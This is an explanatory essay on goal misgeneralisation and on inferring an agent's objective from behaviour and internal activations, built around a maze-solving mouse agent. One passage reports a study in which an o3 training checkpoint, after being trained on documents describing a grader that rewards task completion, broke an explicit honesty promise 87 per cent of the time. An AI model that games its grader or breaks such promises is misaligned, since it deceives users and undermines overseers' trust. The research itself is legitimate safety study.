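# Using internal goal representations to choose between objectives that predict the same behaviour

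## Trained agents, their rewards and their goals

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule chosen by its designers rewards some results and not others, and the training algorithm adjusts the program to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The scoring rule doesn't settle what goal the trained program will pursue in a situation that nobody scored, and often several possible goals fit all its observed behaviour. Researchers who study the insides of trained neural networks hope to rule out some of these goals by examining the network as well as its behaviour.

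### The mouse and the cheese

Much of this work began with one small agent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mouse to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of simple video games that generates new layouts automatically. In the original game the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, but Langosco and colleagues always put it in or near the top right corner. In one version it was always exactly in the corner. In others its position varied within a square region around the corner, and the size of the region differed between versions. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later analysed the version with a region of 5×5 squares.

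The basic terms are easiest to learn on this example. The environment is the world in which the agent acts, here the mazes and their rules of movement, and a level is one particular maze. At each step the network receives a picture of the maze, 64 pixels square, and produces probabilities for five actions: the four directions and staying put. This mapping from what the agent observes to what it does is its policy. The reward is a number that the environment returns, in this case 10 points for reaching the cheese, which also ends the episode. Training pushes the policy towards a high expected return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted:

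$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Langosco and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999, so cheese reached at step 100 is worth about 9 points instead of 10, which gives the mouse a slight incentive to hurry. The mouse can't determine from the reward alone whether it earned the points by reaching the cheese or by reaching the corner.

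Training adjusted the network's roughly 3.5 million weights over 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. When the network receives a picture, each layer computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from the layer before it. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every picture. One layer about halfway through the maze network has 32,768 activations.

An objective is what an observer says the agent pursues, written as a reward function or as a target outcome. The mouse's objective could be to reach the cheese or to go to the top right. When the cheese is fixed in the corner, pursuing either objective earns the same reward on every training level. When the cheese can be anywhere in the 5×5 region, the objectives predict slightly different behaviour, because a mouse that has reached the region must still find the square with the cheese, but most of the route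 is the same.

When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse from the fixed-corner version ignored it and went to the corner. The 5×5 mouse was less consistent. Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 levels and kept those in which the cheese lay outside the 5×5 training region and the mouse had to choose at some square between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the remaining 5,239 runs. In the others it usually headed for the top right, though in some mazes it reached neither.

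Mini and colleagues could predict the network's choices with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the point of choice to the cheese, both in a straight line and along the path. Guessing "cheese" every time was 71.4 per cent accurate. The straight-line distance improved the predictions even after they had allowed for path length, so the network was more likely to go to cheese that looked close in the picture, even when the path was no shorter. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which it pursues. One could also describe a single goal that weighs cheese against corner by distance, and these figures do not show which description is right.

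### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. Outside its training conditions, the agent keeps its skills but collects little reward, because it acts as if it were optimising a different reward from the one it was trained on. The reward used in training is the intended objective, and the one the agent appears to optimise is its behavioural objective. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or wanders about. A lost mouse and a mouse that walks straight to an empty corner may score equally badly, so the score alone cannot define the distinction.

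Theirs compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the agent has taken. The first is that an agent with some reward function $R$ produced it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each candidate reward. The second explanation averages in the same way over "devices", fixed rules that turn each observation into an action without reference to any goal. If the reward is low and the agent explanation makes the path more probable on average, the case counts as goal misgeneralisation. The researchers tried this out on a 20×20 grid. A walker that always went to the goal's old position came out as an agent with probability 0.9999. For a walker that moved at random until it hit a memorised route the figure was 0.067. They scripted these paths themselves, though, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable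 in larger environments.

In the same formalism, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a candidate reward after the observations proportional to $p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$. If each observed path is equally likely under "cheese" and "corner", the observations don't change the odds between them.

Sometimes even the designers' intention is unclear. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Seeking lines and seeking yellow objects would have earned the same reward in training, so whether this choice was a failure depends on which of the two the designers wanted.

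Trained agents can have consistent preferences even when nothing in training requires them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them first one object and then another. They then let every agent choose within each of 276 pairs of objects and used some of these choices to fit a score for each object for each agent. On the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of cases. After the second stage of training, agents also still preferred features of the first object, including features that the second reward did not involve. The latest reward therefore does not fully predict what an agent will pursue, and describing the agent as having goals has some predictive value.

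One remedy is to train on distinguishing levels, which are environments where two candidate objectives call for different actions. Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a platform game where an agent trained with the coin always at the far right learns to run right and skips coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another team, repeats the CoinRun experiment and reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes seem harder, as the mouse kept using location as a stand-in for cheese until the cheese was spread over quite a large region. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that standard training in a similar maze misgeneralised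 until about 10 per cent of the levels placed the cheese away from the corner.

However, a designer who hasn't considered that the agent might be pursuing the corner has no reason to move the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues partly solve this problem with a second program that selects levels on which the agent's return falls far short of the best possible. With this program, a 1 per cent share of distinguishing levels was enough in the cheese maze. But the program has to find such levels or be able to build them, which is a demanding requirement outside a toy maze.

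### What training rewards and what a network optimises

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out a theory of the gap between reward and goal. Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights and keeps those that score well. The paper calls the training algorithm the base optimizer and its scoring rule the base objective. The trained network may also run a search of its own, over possible actions or plans, and select among them by a criterion that it represents internally. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta"), and its criterion is the mesa-objective. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective directly; it is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door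 is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" are equivalent until the doors are a different colour. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, and success at a task does not prove that it is one. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. Its behaviour can still be described by an objective, so a good fit to behaviour is weak evidence that a system has a mesa-objective.

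Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not address whether the mouse is a mesa-optimizer. A looser notion may suit the mouse better. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They regard the extent of such planning as an open question for model-free policies like the mouse, which have no built-in component for predicting consequences. A network may have learned only a large set of habits, something like "bear up and right unless there is cheese close by", with nothing inside it that corresponds to an objective.

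### Looking inside, and planting an answer

Researchers often use three tools to find out. A probe is a small model that they train to predict a fact, such as the position of the cheese, from a network's activations. A steering vector is a direction that they add to or subtract from the activations to change what the network does. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe carries out a particular computation. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the maze network that track the cheese, and they could partly redirect the mouse by editing them.

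A network may hold information about cheese without acting on it much, so findings like that do not show that the goal has been located. The term "goal representation" is best kept for activations that carry information about a target and that the agent uses to choose its actions. Even then, a network that uses the position of the cheese on some levels may use the position of the corner on others.

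Researchers disagree about how much internal representations can reveal about an agent's goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that there is no established method for attributing goals to agents, and they argue for examining internals alongside behaviour. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the skill, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well because good behaviour happens to serve that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either kind of evidence can measure goal-directedness objectively. They borrow an example from earlier work on measuring goal-directedness, in which a mouse is in a maze with cheese. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to hunger, and someone who trains a probe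 has to decide in advance which of these to look for. The objection is strongest for fine distinctions like these, and weaker for goals such as reaching the cheese and reaching a corner, which a researcher can separate by building a suitable maze.

With large language models, it is much harder to build a case where the candidate objectives predict different behaviour. A model trained on rewards from an automated grader may be doing what its developers intend or whatever it believes the grader scores highly, and the two look identical whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by further training models on invented documents in which the grader rewards something other than what users or developers want. One model was a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3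 that included no safety training. It broke an explicit promise of honesty 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty.

Such a measurement is hard to check on a new model because the right answer is unknown. Højmark and colleagues therefore first trained models to please one known party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership) and tested whether their method could identify which. An early version, which used documents describing one party's wishes at a time, could not. The models shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents named, apparently because they inferred that the party they were trained to please would agree. The researchers could see this fault only because they knew the true target, and they redesigned the method so that two parties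 always disagreed.

This is the argument for using a planted objective, which researchers put into a network to test methods for finding it. But Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that how easily a trained-in behaviour can be detected depends strongly on how the training went. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a useful test network should keep its general abilities and show no unrealistic traces of the planting.

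Suppose researchers train a simulated mouse to have the objective "reach the cheese", then test two methods for recovering objectives using only mazes where the cheese is always in the same corner. One method answers that the mouse is seeking the cheese and the other that it is seeking the corner, and both answers predict every step it takes. The first question is whether anything in the mouse's activations or circuits can favour one answer when its behaviour favours neither. The second is whether a benchmark should score the first method higher for naming the objective the researchers planted. This depends on the first question, because if the internals can't separate the two answers, the higher score only rewards a lucky guess.

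## When different objectives produce the same behaviour

A researcher can separate "reach the cheese" from "reach the corner" by moving the cheese. Other pairs of objectives predict different behaviour only when the rules of movement change, and some predict the same behaviour in every environment that anyone could build. If a new maze can separate two objectives, a researcher has little need to look inside the network to choose between them.

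### Objectives that agree on the training levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this case precisely. They distinguish the true goal $R$, which the designers intend, from a proxy goal $\tilde{R}$, and write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under goal $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

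$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy has a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. When $C$ is 0, every level is one or the other.

Because of the words "at least one", a level can count as distinguishing even when the mouse's route doesn't show which objective it has. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on only one of them. The level counts as distinguishing because a mouse that seeks the corner may take either route, but if the mouse takes the route with the cheese, we can't tell whether it was seeking the corner or the cheese.

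The definition is also asymmetric because it tests whether training would penalise the proxy. In a level with cheese and a gem at equal distances, if the true goal is "reach either" and the proxy is "reach the cheese", every optimal policy for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the goals are swapped, the level becomes distinguishing, because a mouse that takes the gem satisfies "reach either" but earns nothing for "reach the cheese". Two objectives are behaviourally equivalent only if they have the same optimal policies. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use this stricter condition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* when they call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives.

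Including a few distinguishing levels in training doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn the intended objective. If returns range from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training can stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, and $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, then it can stop at the proxy policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect, but it shows only that this outcome is possible, because they don't model which policies training tends to find.

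Friedl and colleagues prove something similar for any training method that may return any agent with optimal behaviour in training. In one of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" both produce optimal behaviour in training. The two objectives lead to different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, but the developers can't use such code to distinguish them in the ordinary way because they don't know the right answers for it. The result assumes that training doesn't favour some agents over others that do equally well, but real training algorithms do. For example, the mouse that trained with the cheese fixed in the corner later ignored cheese elsewhere, although "reach the cheese" would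 have earned the same reward in training.

### Objectives that agree until the dynamics change

The dynamics of an environment are the probabilities $\tau(s,a)$ with which action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each possible next state. They are trivial in an ordinary maze, where a step to the right takes the mouse one square to the right unless there is a wall, but they matter more when actions can fail.

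Suppose a mouse stands in front of a doorway. If it steps through, it reaches the cheese with probability 0.8 and otherwise falls into a pit, and the episode ends either way. It can instead leave by a side exit for a certain reward of 0.6. One reward function gives 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for falling into the pit. Another gives 0.8 for stepping through the doorway, whatever happens next. Stepping through has an expected reward of 0.8 under both, so both predict that the mouse will do it. If a researcher rebuilds the doorway so that only half of the attempts succeed, the expected reward for stepping through falls to 0.5 under the first function, and the mouse should take the side exit. Under the second it is still 0.8, so the mouse should still step through.

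Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this relation between rewards $S'$-redistribution, where $S'$ stands for the state that follows an action. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour.) Two rewards differ by $S'$-redistribution if, for every state and action, the gaps between them cancel out once each possible next state $s'$ is weighted by its probability $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$:

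$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R_1(s,a,s') - R_2(s,a,s')\bigr) = 0$$

The reward for an impossible transition can therefore take any value without changing behaviour. For example, a mouse that can only walk behaves the same even if the reward for jumping from one end of a maze to the other is a million.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a reward in one environment and use it in another. Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics change at all, even in a single state, some of the rewards that fitted the old behaviour are as far apart as two rewards can be in the new environment. This may matter less in practice, because after a small change two rewards can only diverge this much if they differ by very large, offsetting amounts on particular outcomes, and a researcher may have good grounds for ruling out such rewards in advance.

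Some layouts also narrow down the reward more than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two gridworlds with the same reward features but different arrangements of squares. The teaching in the second gridworld is compatible with every reward that the teaching in the first allows, plus others. A learner taught only in the second can therefore settle on a reward that fails in the first.

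### Objectives that agree in every environment

The simplest way for different objectives to produce the same behaviour is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If every reward doubles, so that a mouse gets 20 points for cheese instead of 10, its best route stays the same.

Potential shaping is less obvious. It starts from a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to every state, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

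$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the mouse adds up these extra payments along a route, with the usual discounting, nearly everything cancels. The $\gamma\Phi(s')$ that it gains on entering a state is exactly what it pays on leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, provided that the potential is 0 where the episode ends:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t R'(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

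The mouse can't change where it started, so every route gains or loses the same amount.

A corridor of four squares shows the effect. The mouse starts in square 1, and the episode ends when it reaches the cheese in square 4. The sparse reward is 1 for entering square 4 and 0 for every other step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the potential is minus the distance to square 4. The value of a square is the expected return from that square if the mouse acts optimally.

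| Square | Potential | Sparse reward for stepping right | Value under sparse reward | Shaped reward for stepping right | Value under shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 3.81 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For the first step, the shaped reward is $0 + 0.9 \times (-2) - (-3) = 1.2$. The value of square 1 is $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$ under the sparse reward and $1.2 + 0.9 \times 1.1 + 0.81 \times 2 = 3.81$ under the shaped one. The shaped value is higher by 3, which is the negative of the potential of square 1.

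The shaped reward doesn't encourage pacing up and down, even though it rewards steps that don't reach the cheese, because stepping back from square 2 to square 1 earns a reward of −0.7. A mouse that paced between these squares for ever would collect exactly 3, against 0 under the sparse reward. Shaping therefore adds 3 to this route too, and it is still worse than walking straight to the cheese. The margin between good and bad actions doesn't change either. In square 2, stepping right is worth 0.9 and stepping left 0.729 under the sparse reward, compared with 2.9 and 2.729 under the shaped reward, a gap of 0.171 in both cases.

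A network's internal values can differ between objectives that produce the same behaviour. If the network tracks value under the sparse reward, that value would rise as the mouse approaches the cheese, whereas under the shaped reward it would fall. A probe could detect this difference if the network computes values at all. It might not, because the gap of 0.171 is enough to choose the right action, and a network that computes only such gaps contains no values for a probe to detect.

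Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case of shaping in which every state has potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$. It is harmless only if the agent keeps receiving $c$ after the episode ends. Otherwise, a positive $c$ gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode.

Shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged whatever the dynamics, but only for one discount factor. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses a stricter test, under which two rewards are equivalent only if they have the same optimal policies for every set of actions, dynamics and discount factor. For rewards that depend only on the agent's state, it shows that two rewards pass this test only if one can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3,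 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard these as the same incentives in different units, like dollars and cents, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain by choosing between them. The two corridor rewards are a better candidate for such a choice, because one is given for arriving and the other for making progress.

### Rewards that rank every policy alike

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions give the same ranking of all policies in an environment by expected return if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. The theorem does not cover reward functions that agree only on the best policies. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the dynamics and discount factor stay fixed.

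One direction is easy. Scaling multiplies all returns by the same positive number, shaping adds the same amount to all of them, and redistribution leaves them alone. For the other direction, it helps to write the expected return as a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a,s'} \eta^{\pi}(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s')$$

The weight $\eta^{\pi}(s,a,s')$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ makes the transition, with later occurrences discounted. If two weighted sums rank all policies alike, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So after rescaling, the difference between the two rewards must add the same amount to every policy's return, and only shaping and redistribution do this.

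Observers rarely see a ranking of all policies, however. If they see only the best policy, many more rewards fit. Consider a mouse that chooses once between three exits. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 send it to the first exit, and so do rewards of 3, 1 and 2, though they disagree about which exit is second best. Blocking the first exit would separate them. Skalse and Abate characterise all the rewards that share a set of optimal policies: pick any function $\psi$ as the new value of each state, then choose rewards $R_2$ so that

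$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\psi(S')\right] \leq \psi(s)$$

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. The other actions must fall short, but by how much is a free choice. Pairs of rewards that share their optimal policies and rank the rest differently exist in every environment, except one with a single state and two actions.

An agent's behaviour reveals more about its reward if the agent sometimes makes mistakes, provided that worse mistakes are rarer. A standard model makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking the action and then behaving optimally, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. If $\beta = 10$ and the corridor mouse can go left or right from square 2, it steps right about 85 per cent of the time under both the sparse and the shaped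 reward, because $Q$ is 0.171 higher for right than for left under both. Doubling the reward would raise this to about 97 per cent. Skalse and Abate show that such an agent's policy determines its reward up to shaping and redistribution. The policy also determines the reward's scale, but only if the observer knows $\beta$, since doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, identify the missing information for a closely related model, in which the agent gets a bonus of size $\lambda$ for keeping its choices random. Given the agent's policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ whatever, exactly one reward produces that policy and has $v$ as its value function:

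$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

In a maze with 100 squares and four actions, the reward consists of 400 unknown numbers. The policy supplies 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1. The missing 100 are the values of the squares, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Anyone who could read them from inside the agent could calculate the reward.

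### A plan and a reward, or another plan and another reward

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent as a pair of a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which takes a reward and returns a policy. The pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner makes them fit, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return $\pi$.

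In the corridor, a far-sighted planner with the sparse reward walks right because it takes the cheese at the end into account. With the same reward, a planner that looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer any action in squares 1 and 2, where every action gives 0. If it has the shaped reward instead, it walks right too, because stepping right gives 1.2, 1.1 and then 2, each time more than any alternative. The two pairs of planner and reward produce the same steps, but the first agent is pursuing distant cheese, while the second is just taking the next step with the highest reward.

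This works in any environment if the potential is the value function itself. The shaped reward for an action is then, on average, 0 if the action is optimal and negative otherwise (it is −0.171 for stepping left in square 2). Because this reward already includes the results of planning, a one-step planner can use it alone to choose optimal actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann list other pairs that always fit. For the corridor mouse they would include:

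- a planner that walks right regardless, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a one-step planner, with a reward of 1 for stepping right and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that picks the worst available action, with a reward of −1 for stepping right and 0 for anything else.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these contrived pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and by this measure the contrived pairs are close to the simplest that fit. Any pair that fits can be run to produce the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into one of the pairs above. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost no length, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation of human behaviour most people would accept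 is considerably more complex than the contrived ones.

They study human preferences and treat a person as a policy observed from outside. Researchers who study a trained network have its weights, so they can examine the planner directly. A far-sighted planner has to compute something about squares that the mouse has not reached, while a one-step planner doesn't have to. This access helps with some pairs, but not all. A network that picks the action with the lowest "cost" is easy to redescribe as one that picks the action with the highest reward, and whether such redescriptions are rival answers or the same answer depends on what counts as a correct description.

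In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that very mild mistakes about the planner, meaning how an agent's behaviour depends on its reward, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### What new environments can settle

If the planner is known, a well-chosen series of environments can reveal much about an agent's reward function. Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can set the dynamics of each environment and watch an optimal agent act in it. To find the state with the highest reward, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose whether to stay in one state of each pair or move to the other. The experimenter can test all the pairs in a single environment, so each environment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the state with the lowest reward. Then, for each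 remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches, which shows where the state's reward lies between the two extremes.

The number of environments needed grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 21 environments are enough. Seven are used to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles. This recovers a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and a constant. A constant reward can never be ruled out, because it makes every policy optimal and therefore fits whatever the agent does.

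Amin and Singh concede that such control over an environment is unrealistic, and they also consider an experimenter who can only add walls. In their example, a mouse takes the shortest path to a square $x$. The only reward might be at $x$, or there might also be a smaller one at $y$, which the mouse collects when $y$ lies on a shortest path. By adding walls, the experimenter learns that $y$ attracts the mouse, and that the mouse prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most four. In simulations on 10×10 grids, where the largest reward was 10, the best single-maze method had an error of more than 5.

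For agents with the randomness bonus, two environments are usually enough to recover the reward up to a constant, according to Cao and colleagues, provided that the reward is the same in both and the dynamics or discount factors differ sufficiently. The scale is no longer ambiguous because they assume that the size of the bonus is known. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails. Two candidate rewards remain indistinguishable if one potential turns the first into the second in one environment, and another potential does the same in the other environment.

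In the corridor, a second discount factor is enough to distinguish the sparse reward from the shaped one. If both rewards stay the same and $\gamma$ drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the best route is still to the right under both, but in square 2 the difference in value between stepping right and stepping left is now 0.375 under the sparse reward and 1.675 under the shaped one. A mouse that makes random errors would step left noticeably more often under the sparse reward.

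Nobody can run this experiment on the maze network, because its discount factor was a setting of the training algorithm and the finished network has no input for it. Researchers can change the layout, but the proofs also require the agent to behave optimally, or with errors of a known kind, in every new environment. A trained network may be bad at unfamiliar mazes. The 5×5 mouse sometimes reached neither the cheese nor the corner, and a method that assumed competence would infer a spurious reward from where it ended up.

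### What it takes to break a tie

Suppose that objectives $A$ and $B$ predict the same behaviour in every environment that the researchers can test. Let $b$ be the behaviour they have observed and $i$ something they have found inside the network. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the objectives are then

$$\frac{P(A \mid b,i)}{P(B \mid b,i)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(b \mid A)}{P(b \mid B)} \times \frac{P(i \mid A,b)}{P(i \mid B,b)}$$

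The first factor on the right is the odds before any observation. The other two are likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each piece of evidence is under $A$ and under $B$. The ratio for behaviour is 1 because the two objectives predict it equally well, and more recordings of behaviour don't change that. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards lead to the same policy, the data have the same distribution under both, so no method that uses only these data can separate them.

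This holds for a fixed planner. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of a policy given a reward is undefined until we assign probabilities to the possible planners. Suppose a far-sighted planner and a one-step planner are equally likely in the corridor. With the shaped reward, both walk straight to the cheese. With the sparse reward, the far-sighted planner still does, but the one-step planner has to guess in squares 1 and 2. If it picks between two actions at random in each, it walks straight to the cheese only a quarter of the time. The probability of the straight walk is therefore 1 under the shaped reward and 0.625 under the sparse one, which favours the shaped reward by a ratio of 1.6. An assumption about planners can thus be mistaken for evidence from behaviour.

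With the planner fixed, only the internal finding can distinguish the two objectives, and it does so only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Finding that a network represents the cheese's position is not enough, since a corner-seeking network may represent it too, perhaps because the cheese is conspicuous in the picture. To compare the likelihoods, researchers need to count how often the finding occurs in reference networks for each objective, taking those networks' objectives as known.

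The numbers in this table are invented. They describe 20 reference networks that seek cheese and 20 that seek the corner.

| Finding | Cheese-seeking networks | Corner-seeking networks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe recovers the position of the cheese | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 1.06 |
| Editing the activations that track the cheese redirects the mouse | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4 |

Suppose we start with a 50 per cent probability that a new network seeks cheese. A successful probe raises it to only 51 per cent. A successful edit raises it from 50 to 80 per cent, and a failed one lowers it to 20. We can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios for the probe and the edit, because both findings concern the same activations and are unlikely to be independent.

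The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If networks with this kind of training usually seek the corner, and the odds are 4 to 1 against cheese, a successful edit only brings the odds to even. Twenty networks per group is also a small sample. If three networks in each group had given the opposite result, the counts would be 13 and 7 and the ratio would drop below 2.

Researchers can label a reference network as cheese-seeking after testing it on distinguishing levels, but to get such a network they will probably have to train it on distinguishing levels too. The network they want to judge had no such training. A difference between the reference groups might then reflect the mazes the networks were trained on rather than their objectives, and the ratio of 4 might not apply to the network being judged.

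No change of layout makes the two corridor rewards predict different behaviour, so behaviour in new mazes can't supply the labels. Researchers could train one group of networks on the sparse reward and another on the shaped reward, then look for internal differences. They would know which reward they had used to train each network, but not necessarily the network's objective.

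## Reading goals from activations and value estimates

To find out whether the mouse is seeking the cheese, a researcher can start by checking whether the network represents the cheese's location. Probes can test this easily, using only recordings of the network's activations, but it is harder to decide what a successful probe means.

### Training a probe

*High-level interpretability*, a 2023 research post, applies probes to the maze networks. The researchers typically ran a network on 1,500 images of mazes with objects in varied positions. For layers throughout the network, they recorded the activations on each image and labelled them with the position of an object, such as the cheese. They then trained a probe for each layer to predict the position from the activations, and tested it on mazes not used in training.

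The probes were linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results:

$$\hat{x} = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_n h_n + b$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the activations and $\hat{x}$ is the prediction, for example how far to the right the cheese is. Training the probe sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ but does not change the maze network.

The maze network's layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every point of the picture. Each layer therefore outputs a stack of maps, called channels, that keep the layout of the maze. A full-image probe takes in whole maps at once and predicts a coordinate. Its score is 1 if every prediction is exact, 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average position, and negative if it does worse. A convolutional probe takes in one point of the maps at a time and predicts whether the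 cheese is there. Its score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would score 0.5.

Suppose a layer has 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. A full-image probe on the whole layer has 32,768 weights and is trained on only 1,500 mazes. With so many weights, it can usually reproduce its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only the score on held-out mazes is informative. A convolutional probe on the same layer has 128 weights, and each maze supplies 256 examples.

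### What to compare the score with

A high probe score on held-out mazes doesn't show that training taught the network to track the cheese. The cheese is visible in the picture, and a convolutional network passes on much of the picture's layout even if its weights are random. Convolutional probes on an untrained maze network scored above 0.5. The network also has residual connections, which add earlier values to later layers, and the probe scores jumped at the layers where this happens. Researchers therefore need to train the same probe on an untrained network of the same design, and on the raw picture, for comparison.

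The researchers at first described probe scores as a stand-in for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. A commenter objected that this was "definitely wrong", and they added the correction to the post. If $C$ is the position of the cheese, $X$ the picture and $h(X)$ the activations computed from it, the data processing inequality states that

$$I(C; h(X)) \leq I(C; X)$$

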